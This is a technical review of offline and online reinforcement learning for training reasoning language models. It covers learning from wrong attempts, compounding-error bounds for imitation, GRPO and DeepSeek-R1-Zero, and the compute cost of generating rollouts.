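In January 2026, Lu and colleagues applied offline reinforcement learning to a much stronger model and much longer traces. They built PCL-Reasoner-V1.5 from PCL-Reasoner-V1, their 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1-0528.

To find questions that were hard but solvable, the researchers started with those in NVIDIA's mathematics set that DeepSeek's model had answered at great length, and dropped any it had answered correctly all eight times. PCL-Reasoner-V1 then generated eight answers to each of the remaining 6,068 questions, or 48,544 in total. The researchers removed every question whose eight answers were all right or all wrong, since these offered no contrast between right and wrong answers. They also removed correct answers longer than 48,000 tokens, so that the model wouldn't learn to prefer length itself. Of the remaining 30,215 answers, 14,512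 were correct and received a reward R of +1, and 15,703 were wrong and received -1.

The loss is simpler than DPO's or OREO's:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i R_i\left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,<t})\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

The bracketed term is the probability of the whole of answer i, and the exponent turns it into the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Without the exponent, long answers would have probabilities too small to work with. If every token in a 20,000-token answer had a probability of 0.9, the whole answer would have a probability of about 10⁻⁹¹⁵, but the geometric mean would still be 0.9.

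Minimising the loss raises this average for correct answers and lowers it for wrong ones. The method needs no pairs, reference model or value network. It doesn't locate the mistake in a wrong answer, so it penalises every token. Training ran for 800 steps of 128 answers, or about 3.4 passes through the data.

On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.9%, and on the 2025 AIME from 84.2% to 85.6%. Answers became 36% longer on average on the first test and 53% longer on the second. Each test has only 30 problems, so the gains amount to about one and a half problems in 2024 and less than half a problem in 2025. Lu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces the effect of random variation between attempts, but the results still depend on which 30 problems the test contains.

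The improvement came mainly on questions that needed more than 32,000 tokens of reasoning, where the earlier model had done badly. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid past errors and explore more thoroughly. But it may simply have learned to keep working past the length at which its earlier examples ended, since the SFT stage had excluded every answer longer than 32,000 tokens, while the offline stage included correct answers of up to 48,000. SFT on the model's own long, correct answers might have taught it the same thing.

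Lu and colleagues don't report that control, so we can't tell from their results how much the 15,703 wrong answers contributed. They argue that offline training is more stable and uses less compute, partly because a developer can generate the answers once and reuse them to test many settings. Those are good engineering arguments, but they don't report an online run from the same checkpoint, so we can't tell whether GRPO would have scored lower. Lanchantin and colleagues did compare offline and online training under matched conditions, using DPO.

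### When penalties hit the wrong tokens

Oh and colleagues compared Lu and colleagues' loss with SFT on correct attempts, using smaller models. They had each model write eight attempts at every MATH training problem, then trained it on those attempts with several methods. The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven groups of mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
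|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| SFT on correct attempts | 40.8 | 45.7 | 29.0 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| Loss of Lu and colleagues | 46.3 | 47.4 | 29.7 |
| The same loss with FPA | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

For Qwen3-4B-Base, adding the incorrect attempts raised scores by 5 to 7 points, even with the older methods. For the other two models, the benefit was small or absent. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct hardly improved with any method.

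Oh and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to *gradient entanglement*. Correct and incorrect solutions to a mathematics problem share many symbols and intermediate steps, so an update that suppresses a wrong solution also suppresses text that appears in correct ones. The updates from wrong solutions also tend to be larger, so they can outweigh the reinforcement from correct solutions. In their training runs, the probabilities of correct and incorrect attempts fell together. After about 14,000 steps of one run using Lu and colleagues' loss function, accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, dropped sharply. Lu and colleagues trained for 800 steps, which may have been too few to reveal such a collapse.

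A solution's influence on the loss shrinks as its probability falls, but this only partly protects against damage. By the time a wrong solution has become improbable, training may already have lowered the probability of text it shares with correct solutions. Future Policy Approximation (FPA) reduces the influence earlier. It estimates each attempt's future probability by extrapolating the change from the reference model to the current one, then uses that estimate to weight the attempt.

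Suppose the average token probability of a wrong attempt has fallen from 0.8 to 0.7. The ordinary weight would be 0.7. With an extrapolation strength of 2, FPA gives a weight of roughly 0.7³/0.8², or 0.54, ignoring a rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The penalty therefore weakens before the probability has fallen to 0.54. To check the forecasts, the researchers extrapolated from a model at 5,000 steps and compared the result with the real model at 20,000 steps. The divergence from the real model was 0.67 with extrapolation and 12.69 without it.

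Simply reducing the negative reward from -1 to -0.5 didn't help; the average on Qwen3-4B-Base was 45.1. The benefit seems to come from weakening particular penalties at the right time. The same idea helped less on programming tests, where the average was 41.6%, compared with 40.8% for the unmodified loss.

FPA was also faster than DAPO, an online method. On two H200 GPUs, FPA reached 73% on MATH500 in about 3 hours, including an hour to generate the data, while DAPO took about 17. The comparison doesn't show the best score either method could eventually reach.

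### Failures from other writers

In the experiments above, the attempts mostly came from the model in training or a closely related model. Developers also have many failed attempts by stronger models and by people. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) describes a way to use a teacher's wrong traces, which ordinary distillation discards. The student trains first on the correct traces, then on pairs of a correct and an incorrect trace for the same problem.

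*Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model, already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on pairs of R1's best and worst answers. Plain DPO raised the model's AIME score from 75.8% to 78.5% but cut its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 72.8% to 59.7%. Its average over five benchmarks fell from 71.6 to 70.9, and its answers became 25% longer.

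The researchers blamed DPO's sensitivity to length. DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens, so a longer response can dominate the comparison. LD-DPO, the length-desensitised version, gives full weight to tokens only up to the length of the shorter response in the pair and multiplies the log-probabilities of the rest by 0.3. The model trained with LD-DPO averaged 74.9, 3.3 points higher than the starting model.

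Most of that gain came from Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. The score there rose by 10.1 points. The 2024 AIME score rose by 1.7 points, or half a problem, and the programming score rose by 2.9, while the graduate-level science score did not rise. So the experiment gives stronger evidence of better general responses than of better mathematical reasoning.

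People have already written large numbers of both correct and incorrect programs. Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used CodeNet, a collection of 14 million submissions to about 4,000 programming problems. Programs earned +1 for passing all their tests, -0.1 for failing a test, -0.5 for running too long, -0.6 for crashing and -1 for not compiling. The researchers put solutions in groups of four, each with at least one right and one wrong, and compared every reward with the group's average. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model solved a problem from the APPS+ benchmark in a single attempt.

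| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| SFT | 9.2% | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 12.1% | 2.7% |

Offline reinforcement learning worked better than imitation on hard problems but worse on easy ones. With ten attempts per problem, the success rate on competition problems rose from 8.2% to 11.5% after offline reinforcement learning but fell to 6.3% after imitation through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Offline training did not improve results on MBPP, a set of simple problems where the model already scored 64.4%.

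The 0.5-billion-parameter model barely improved on APPS+ when wrong programs had negative weights. It did better once the researchers made all the weights positive. Wrong programs still counted for less than right ones, but training now raised their probability too, so the small model was benefiting from weighted imitation. Wu and colleagues caution that they tried few reward settings and learning rates.

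### Which wrong attempts help?

A wrong attempt is most useful when the model could plausibly have written it. Training a model against a mistake it would never make teaches it little, and may penalize unfamiliar wording instead of faulty reasoning. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) reports this problem in several smaller student models trained on the right and wrong attempts a teacher produced during its own reinforcement learning. DPO alone helped the strong students, but it was unstable, and the weaker students' performance collapsed.

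To address this, the researchers first used SFT on problems the teacher had always solved, to familiarize the student with the teacher's style. They then used DPO on problems the teacher had solved only some of the time, ordered from easy to hard. For each problem, they paired the teacher's most probable correct attempt with its most probable incorrect one, since students tended to assign them high probability too. On average, this matched ordinary distillation from the finished teacher without generating any new answers.

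To learn from wrong attempts, a model also needs a correct one to compare them with, or at least some evidence about where they failed. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one way to get that evidence, a method called BCPG-NSA. It uses a language model and a PRM to pick out the correct steps in failed attempts so that training can use them. The method depends on judges that, as Hard2Verify showed, miss many errors on difficult problems.

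The hardest problems often contribute nothing to training on a fixed dataset. Lu and colleagues, Oh and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues all removed problems for which they had no correct solution. A developer could keep these problems and penalise the failures, but a penalty doesn't show the model what to do instead. If a model learns only that 5x = 6x - 7 leads to failure, some of the lost probability may move to the correct 5x = 6x - 14, and some to 5x = 6x - 21 or an entirely different plan. The fixed dataset has no scores for these new continuations unless it already includes them, whereas online training would sample and score them.

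Lu and colleagues accept that offline reinforcement learning is generally limited by the best examples in its dataset, and recommend it for models that already perform well. This limit doesn't strictly cap test scores, because a model that solves a type of problem one time in four can learn to solve it most of the time, and it can apply a good method from the data to new problems. A value function may also help it combine a good opening from one attempt with a good ending from another. But if no stored attempt contains a method that works, the model can't learn one from the rewards. As training changes the model, the attempts written by its earlier version also represent fewer of the mistakes it now makes.

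## Why might a fixed dataset fail on longer tasks?

A fixed dataset can fail on longer tasks because a model's own mistakes can lead it into situations that the examples never show. A longer task gives the model more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps that the mistake can affect. An early theorem showed that the worst-case loss from imitation grows with the square of the task's length. Newer theory shows that imitation can do much better under certain conditions. But flawless solutions teach a model little about recovering from mistakes, and offline methods that learn from rewards have other problems with long tasks.

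### How errors compound

The argument comes from robotics, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give its standard form. A learner copies an expert's demonstrations of a task with T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert visits, the learner picks a different action with an average probability of ε per step. If J is the expected total cost, the learner π and the expert π* satisfy

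$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

T is squared because the learner has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner has at most a 10% chance of leaving the expert's path. After that, it may get every remaining step wrong, making up to 100 mistakes. The expected number of extra mistakes is therefore at most 10.

The learner loses 10 steps on average only if all the risk falls on the first step, with a 10% chance of a mistake there and no chance of one later. If the risk is the same at every step and the learner loses every step from its first mistake onwards, it loses about 4.9 steps on average. That is still far more than the 0.1 steps it would lose if each mistake affected only one step.

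| Steps (T) | T²ε, with ε = 0.001 | Most that the learner can lose | Tε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

The total loss can't exceed T, so with this error rate the quadratic bound stops being informative at 1,000 steps.

Reasoning traces are very long if each token counts as a step, yet models trained by imitation solve hard problems. The distilled model of Lu and colleagues averaged 22,535 tokens per response on the 2024 AIME and got 85.7% of the answers right. If every token had an independent 0.001 chance of ruining the answer, the model would succeed about once in six billion attempts. Under the same assumption of independence, its score implies a chance of roughly 1 in 146,000 per token. The model surely departs from its teacher's text more often than that, but most departures must be harmless, either because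 they only change the wording or because the model corrects the mistake later.

### Correcting the learner on its own path

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects expert advice in the states the learner reaches by itself.

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations.
2. The learner attempts the task.
3. The expert states what it would have done in each state that the learner visited.
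4. The learner trains on all the data collected so far, then attempts the task again.

After enough rounds of DAgger, the extra cost is at most about uTε, plus a term that doesn't grow with T. ε is the error rate on the learner's own states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 1, the bound in the example falls from 10 to about 0.1. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and DAgger doesn't guarantee any improvement.

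For the fraction problem, a dataset of correct solutions never contains the line 5x = 6x - 7, so it has no example of what to write after it. Under DAgger, the model would write that line and the expert would continue from there, perhaps by checking that 7/14 isn't 2/5. Agents can undo some mistakes, such as a bad edit to a file, but often can't undo a payment or deleting the only copy of a file.

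DAgger needs an expert to respond to the learner's states in every round, and this kind of human feedback is too expensive to collect for long traces. On-policy distillation, which descends from DAgger, replaces the expert with a teacher model.

### When imitation avoids the penalty

The quadratic bound takes the error rate ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how good a learner becomes after training on n demonstrations. Earlier proofs had counted wrong actions, but this one uses log loss, the loss that SFT minimises. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 - δ,

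$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

J now stands for reward instead of cost, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 demonstrations would bring the learner within one percentage point of the expert's accuracy, whether the solutions had 6 steps or 6,000. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so these numbers only illustrate the formula.

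The proof uses the chance that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in an attempt. They take the same actions until they first disagree, so this chance is the same on the expert's attempts as on the learner's. Once they disagree, the learner can lose at most R, however many steps remain.

The guarantee depends on several conditions.

- The set of candidate policies must include the expert.
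- The policy must use the same weights at every step, as a transformer does. With separate weights for each step, log |Π| grows with the length of the task.
- The total reward must have a limit that doesn't depend on length. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T.
- The expert must be deterministic. If it chooses actions at random, as a teacher model does when it samples tokens, the guaranteed loss shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. With rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of T.

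Training on reasoning traces meets the conditions on weights and rewards, since one network writes every token and the answer check gives a single 0 or 1. The most doubtful condition is that the learner could match the expert exactly. A 7-billion-parameter student probably can't reproduce a 671-billion-parameter teacher. Foster and colleagues show that log loss still avoids the dependence on length if the mismatch is small by a strict measure, but they leave a full study of mismatch to later work.

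Foster and colleagues also tested the theory by varying the length of several tasks. When imitators controlled a simulated walking figure or played an Atari game for 50 to 500 steps, they didn't fall further behind the expert on longer runs, after rewards were rescaled for length. But a small transformer that had to close brackets in the right order did fall further behind its expert as the sequences got longer. They attribute this to the task itself becoming harder, because the expert's weights also grew, which is a rough sign that it had to represent a more complicated rule. Long reasoning problems are probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, because a longer proof usually requires more than repeating the same steps.

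When the conditions hold, no online imitation method can improve on the offline guarantee for every set of policies, but Foster and colleagues construct cases in which online imitation helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second action can correct any mistake. An online learner can learn the correction instead of the complicated rule, which an offline learner has to copy.

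### Learning to turn back

People who write textbook solutions rarely need such corrections because they already know how to reach the answer. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) studies how this affects a learner that has to search. The paper represents reasoning as finding a path through a graph. A starting point leads to a fork with W branches, only one of which ends at the target. Each branch passes through K pairs of nodes, and L parallel edges connect the two nodes in each pair.

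The model is much simpler than a language model. It chooses each move based only on which edge it just crossed and in which direction. It can't see the target or remember which branches it has tried, so it has to guess at the fork. Before fine-tuning, it gives every permitted move the same probability.

SFT on shortest paths teaches this model to keep moving forward. The examples never move backwards, so training doesn't change how the model leaves a dead end. While retreating, it often reaches a node with one edge leading out of the branch and L edges leading back in. If L = 5, it turns round five times out of six and goes all the way back to the dead end.

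Wei and Kim prove that the expected time to find a target is of order WLᴷ after SFT and WK after RLVR. In their example graph, K = 3 and L = 5. By their recurrence, a model trained on shortest paths needs about 1,580 moves to get from a dead end back to the fork, which is 7 moves away. With one more pair of nodes, it needs about 11,400.

RLVR fixes this by rewarding the model for reaching the target and applying a small penalty for every move. The model's own attempts include wrong branches, so training also changes the probabilities of its backward moves, without anyone having to label them as backtracking. The penalty favours going back by a direct route.

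Offline training can also fix this problem. If the developer trains a fresh copy of the original model on the RLVR model's complete traces, including the wrong turns, the copy also finds targets in a time of order WK. Success in this setting depends on the data showing retreats, not on the learner having collected it. Datasets distilled from reasoning models contain many changes of direction, so the theorem gives more reason for concern about polished human solutions than about such traces.

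The theorem is compatible with the guarantee of Foster and colleagues because the guarantee doesn't apply here. The shortest paths come from an expert with access to the target, and a model without that access could never match the expert. People who write up solutions have a similar advantage over a student facing a new problem, because they already know the solution.

Wei and Kim support their proofs with a simulation of the graph but no experiment on a language model. A real model can read its earlier attempts in its context, and even a little memory helps in the graph. If software stops the model from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction, the search time after SFT falls to order WKL. A real model has also probably seen people correct themselves in its pretraining data. But it uses the same weights for moving forward and for turning back, so training on flawless solutions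 might weaken its existing habit of self-correction. The theorem doesn't cover this possibility, because SFT in the graph leaves the backward moves unchanged.

### A billion recorded steps

If wrong turns in the data help, a large and varied enough dataset might solve the problem. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulated robotics with up to a billion transitions. Each transition records the state, the action and the next state for a single step. Datasets for offline reinforcement learning usually have about a million transitions.

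In tests by Park and colleagues, a robot arm had to rearrange cubes or solve two versions of the puzzle Lights Out by pressing buttons, and a humanoid figure had to cross a giant maze. The researchers made the conditions favourable by giving the learner exact positions instead of camera images and removing goals that might need behaviour outside the data. Similar data was enough to solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects, which suggests that the datasets covered the necessary skills.

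None of the four standard methods, including plain imitation, solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the hardest cube task. Performance often stopped improving well below 100% as the data grew. Using a network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, improved performance on some tasks, but not enough to solve them.

Park and colleagues trace part of the failure to temporal-difference learning, a common way to estimate how good a state is. It trains the estimate for one state to match the reward plus the estimate for the next state, so errors in later estimates pass into earlier ones and accumulate back to the start. To isolate the effect, the researchers used a simulated combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 states, where the correct one of two actions moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the beginning. A method that used 64-step updates did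 much better on long locks than one that used single-step updates, because it passed errors along 64 times less often.

The same change helped on many of the robotics tasks, as did a two-level policy, in which one part picks an intermediate goal and the other works out how to reach it. SHARSA, which shortens the horizon in both ways, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master all of them.

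Only some of this applies to language. As Park and colleagues note, predicting the next token from a recorded trace doesn't build one estimate on another, so SFT avoids that source of error. DPO and the loss function from Lu and colleagues also avoid it, because they have no value function. The warning applies most directly to training agents offline with temporal-difference estimates over hundreds of actions.

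The failure of plain imitation is harder to dismiss. Imitation improved considerably when intermediate goals were added, apparently because choosing the next small movement towards a distant goal is too complicated to learn in one piece. Park and colleagues compare intermediate goals to chain-of-thought reasoning, which also breaks a problem into simpler parts, so a reasoning model may already get some of the same benefit. It also starts with knowledge from pretraining, while the robotics networks learned only from the recorded movements.

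### Easier to check than to write

Online training is the obvious alternative, but it isn't clear why it would work better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) points out that in RLHF, the reward model's scores can't contain any information about people's preferences that wasn't already in the preference data or the starting model, and an offline method such as DPO has access to both. The paper proves that online and offline training lead to the same policies if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

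In practice they don't. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares offline and online training on summarising online posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings for both. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new preference pair. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a model's summary to one written by a person.

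| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

One possible explanation is poor coverage, meaning that the data lacks many of the responses the trained model will produce. The paper cites a proof by Song and colleagues that DPO needs data covering every response the trained model could write, while online methods need less coverage. Both kinds of method try to keep the model close to a reference model, but measuring how far it has moved requires samples from the model during training. Offline methods don't have these samples, so a response missing from the data can become much more likely without increasing the loss. Longer responses are harder to cover, which makes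 the problem worse.

According to the paper, coverage contributes to the gap but probably doesn't explain all of it. Adding an explicit distance penalty to DPO narrows the gap without closing it, and the summarisation experiments used the same form of penalty in both versions. Having more samples doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since nearly tripling the number of posts for online DPO raised the smaller model's win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%.

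The paper's preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple rule for judging takes less data to learn, so the reward model learns it well. Reinforcement learning considers only the policies that are best according to some simple rule, while offline training searches all policies. Making the reward model larger than the policy did not improve its choice among finished summaries, which is consistent with this explanation.

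The paper then tests two cases where checking should be no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, online DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, much less than the gain of nearly 10 points on full summaries. In the other case, the score was based on how many words matched a hidden reference summary, in order. A judge would have to know the reference to apply that rule, and could then copy it. Online training scored 0.352 in this case, no better than the 0.354 for offline DPO.

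These results fit the explanation but don't establish it. Shortening a summary to two words changes much besides the relative difficulty of checking it, and all the experiments use one task and fairly small models. The paper predicts a wider gap on tasks that need longer planning, such as agent tasks, but doesn't test any. In mathematics, checking is much easier than solving when the answer is a number, but verifiers miss errors in competition proofs, which suggests that the difference is smaller for proofs.

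The puzzle also changes when the reward doesn't come from a learned model. Checking a new attempt at the fraction problem against the answer, 14, shows whether that attempt worked, even though the answer was available from the start. Running a new program or clicking a button on a website can reveal facts that were in neither the dataset nor the model.

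## What does online training gain, and what does it cost?

Online training gives a model feedback on the solutions it writes now, including ones that no stored dataset contains. In a direct comparison on mathematics, models trained this way scored about five points higher than one trained offline with the same loss. Generating new attempts every 100 updates worked about as well as generating them after every update. The main drawback is that generating attempts often takes most of the training time, and longer traces make this worse. A long attempt also usually gets only one score, for its final result.

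### One GRPO update

GRPO has become a common algorithm for training reasoning models online. One update works as follows.

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The trainer makes every token more likely in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely in attempts with a negative one.

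Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the fraction problem and two of them reach the correct answer, 14. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of -0.25. Many versions of GRPO, including DeepSeek's, then divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Here the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages become about +1.73 and -0.58.

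If none of the eight attempts is correct, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0. The model learns nothing from the group, although generating it took as much compute as any other. The same happens if all eight are correct. But the model can retry a hard problem after it has improved on others, and a problem it failed on every attempt early in the run may yield a correct attempt later.

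Trainers often make several updates on one set of attempts, so GRPO limits how far those updates can go. For token t of attempt i, let ρ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. GRPO maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_t \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

where G is the size of the group, A is the advantage, and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 - ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε = 0.2, and "14" had a probability of 0.5 when the model wrote it in a correct attempt. Once that probability passes 0.6, the capped term takes over and the attempt stops pushing it up. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first stage of R1's training, which allows far larger changes. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that a low value cancels the updates for many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

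PPO, the older algorithm, estimates advantages with a value model about as large as the policy. DeepSeek argues that this works poorly for long traces because the policy may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial trace. In DeepSeek's test on MATH, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's benefit there was mostly that it needed less memory and less tuning.

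### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek used this procedure to train R1-Zero, which improved without any worked solutions. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to predict text, and each update used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and correct formatting but did not judge the reasoning.

Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Responses grew steadily longer, and the model increasingly checked its work, revisited earlier steps and tried other methods. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The old limit had apparently been cutting off attempts that could have succeeded.

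This was a demonstration, not a controlled experiment. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's pretraining data contained a lot of reasoning text and some web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could therefore build on patterns already present in that data.

Behaviour that the reward didn't measure could also change during training, which is how R1-Zero came to mix English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. That made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

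### How fresh do the attempts have to be?

Even R1-Zero learned partly from attempts made by earlier versions of the model. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at once and split them into 16 batches, one for each update. By the last batch, the attempts came from a model 15 updates behind the one being trained.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested how much such delays matter by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different values of s, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the attempts. For mathematics, they used NuminaMath problems with known answers. They excluded proofs, which are hard to check automatically, and multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess. For DPO, they paired a random correct attempt with a random wrong one. In separate runs, the model answered requests people had sent to ChatGPT, and a reward model picked the best and worst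 responses for each pair. They ran GRPO only with s = 1.

The mathematics columns give accuracy in percent, averaged over 50 attempts per problem. In the other two tests, a language model judges answers to open-ended requests.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
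| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On Math500, offline DPO gained slightly more than half as much as online DPO. The other methods were within two points of one another, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.3 points, so the differences are too small to rank them. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than whether the model ever generated new attempts during training.

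Fresh responses seem to have mattered more for open-ended requests. Refreshing them every 10 updates almost matched fully online training on AlpacaEval but scored 7 points lower on Arena-Hard. When they were refreshed only every 100 updates (s = 100), training was too unstable to use. These runs had only 1,000 prompts, which the model went through in 32 updates, so at s = 100 it trained on the same responses about three times before getting new ones.

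The improvements didn't carry over well from one kind of task to the other. Training on mathematics alone raised the open-ended scores a little, but training on open-ended requests alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. A run that mixed both kept nearly all the mathematics gain, scoring 57.3 on Math500, and slightly improved on the open-ended results.

An occasional refresh might be enough. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that DPO doesn't depend on how the responses were generated, so it can use old ones. A model also changes little over a hundred small updates, so its recent mistakes are probably still typical of it. A refresh also helps with the coverage problem from the previous section. If training has accidentally made a bad response more likely, that response will turn up among the next attempts and receive a low score.

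The result is weak evidence about very long traces, though, because it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and a prompt that didn't ask for a separate thinking phase. Small changes in token probabilities also compound over a long response. If 100 updates made every token 0.1% more likely, a 500-token response would become 1.6 times as likely and a 30,000-token one about ten trillion times. Real changes partly cancel out, but the longer response can still become unrepresentative of the updated model's output much sooner than the shorter one.

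### Generation takes most of the time

A trainer can process all the tokens of a finished trace in parallel, but a model has to generate them one after another. *SortedRL* (2026) explains that memory speed is the main limit on generation, because the hardware must keep reloading the model's weights and its stored context.

In online training, generating responses takes about half of each training step or more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%, and reports 49% with ordinary responses and 58% with long chains of thought in its own tests. *TAILROLL* (2026) reports between 50% and 76%. Lambert says in *Lecture 5* that generation used 5 to 14 times as much computation as the weight updates in the training of Olmo 3, an open reasoning model. The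 GPUs that computed the updates were idle about 75% of the time.

*SortedRL* reports that one round of generation typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. If every update needed its own round, generation alone would take 10 to 14 days for 1,000 updates. This is a good reason to make 16 updates from each round, as DeepSeek did.

A few very long attempts cause much of the delay. *BatchGen* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which 16 GPUs generate 256 attempts. The last eight or fewer to finish, each longer than 40,000 tokens, take 30% to 80% of the generation time while most of the GPUs are idle. Adding processors doesn't help much, since memory limits the speed of a single attempt. *DORA* (2026) argues that these long attempts carry too much useful information to drop. Dropping them would also bias the training data towards problems that the model finishes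 quickly.

Some finished attempts are then useless because every attempt in their group earned the same reward. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of their mathematics problems in each batch for this reason. Lambert lists two common remedies. Developers can test the problems beforehand and keep those that the model solves about 20% to 80% of the time, or they can discard uninformative groups during training and generate replacements. The test results go out of date as the model improves, and replacing groups requires generating more attempts.

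Claims about efficiency are therefore hard to compare. A method can use less compute per step but need more steps to reach the same accuracy. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compared, only 12 reported both more efficient generation and more learning from the generated output. Published measurements also describe single steps or single runs, so they don't show how much the leading developers spend on reinforcement learning overall.

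### Building the checks

Online training needs problems that a program can score, and someone has to build them. DeepSeek's data for R1 included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems and 8,000 bugs to fix. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine.

Even programming contest problems need preparation before they can be used for training. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two contest sites that don't publish their tests. It had a language model write programs to generate candidate tests, then threw out any test that known correct solutions failed. From the rest, it chose tests that exposed the faults in known wrong solutions, because programs that don't work can pass a weak set of tests and be rewarded.

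Training agents online also requires running their environment. Each attempt may have to wait for tools, websites or test suites, and the hardware has to process the growing context again as results come in. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that slow evaluation had kept it from applying large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering, and that R1 had therefore improved little over DeepSeek-V3 on those tasks.

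### Training on slightly old attempts

The usual way to reduce this waiting is asynchronous training, in which generation continues while the model learns from finished attempts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now uses it for nearly all its reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek needed several tries to get asynchronous training to work. The first version launched several extra batches at the start and added a full batch after every update, which caused severe oscillations in the training measurements. The next version started a new problem whenever a GRPO group finished, but one slow attempt could delay its whole group. In the reported system, training interrupts generation as soon as enough samples are ready. *TAILROLL* points out that asynchronous training still leaves some machines idle while others finish the samples for the next update.

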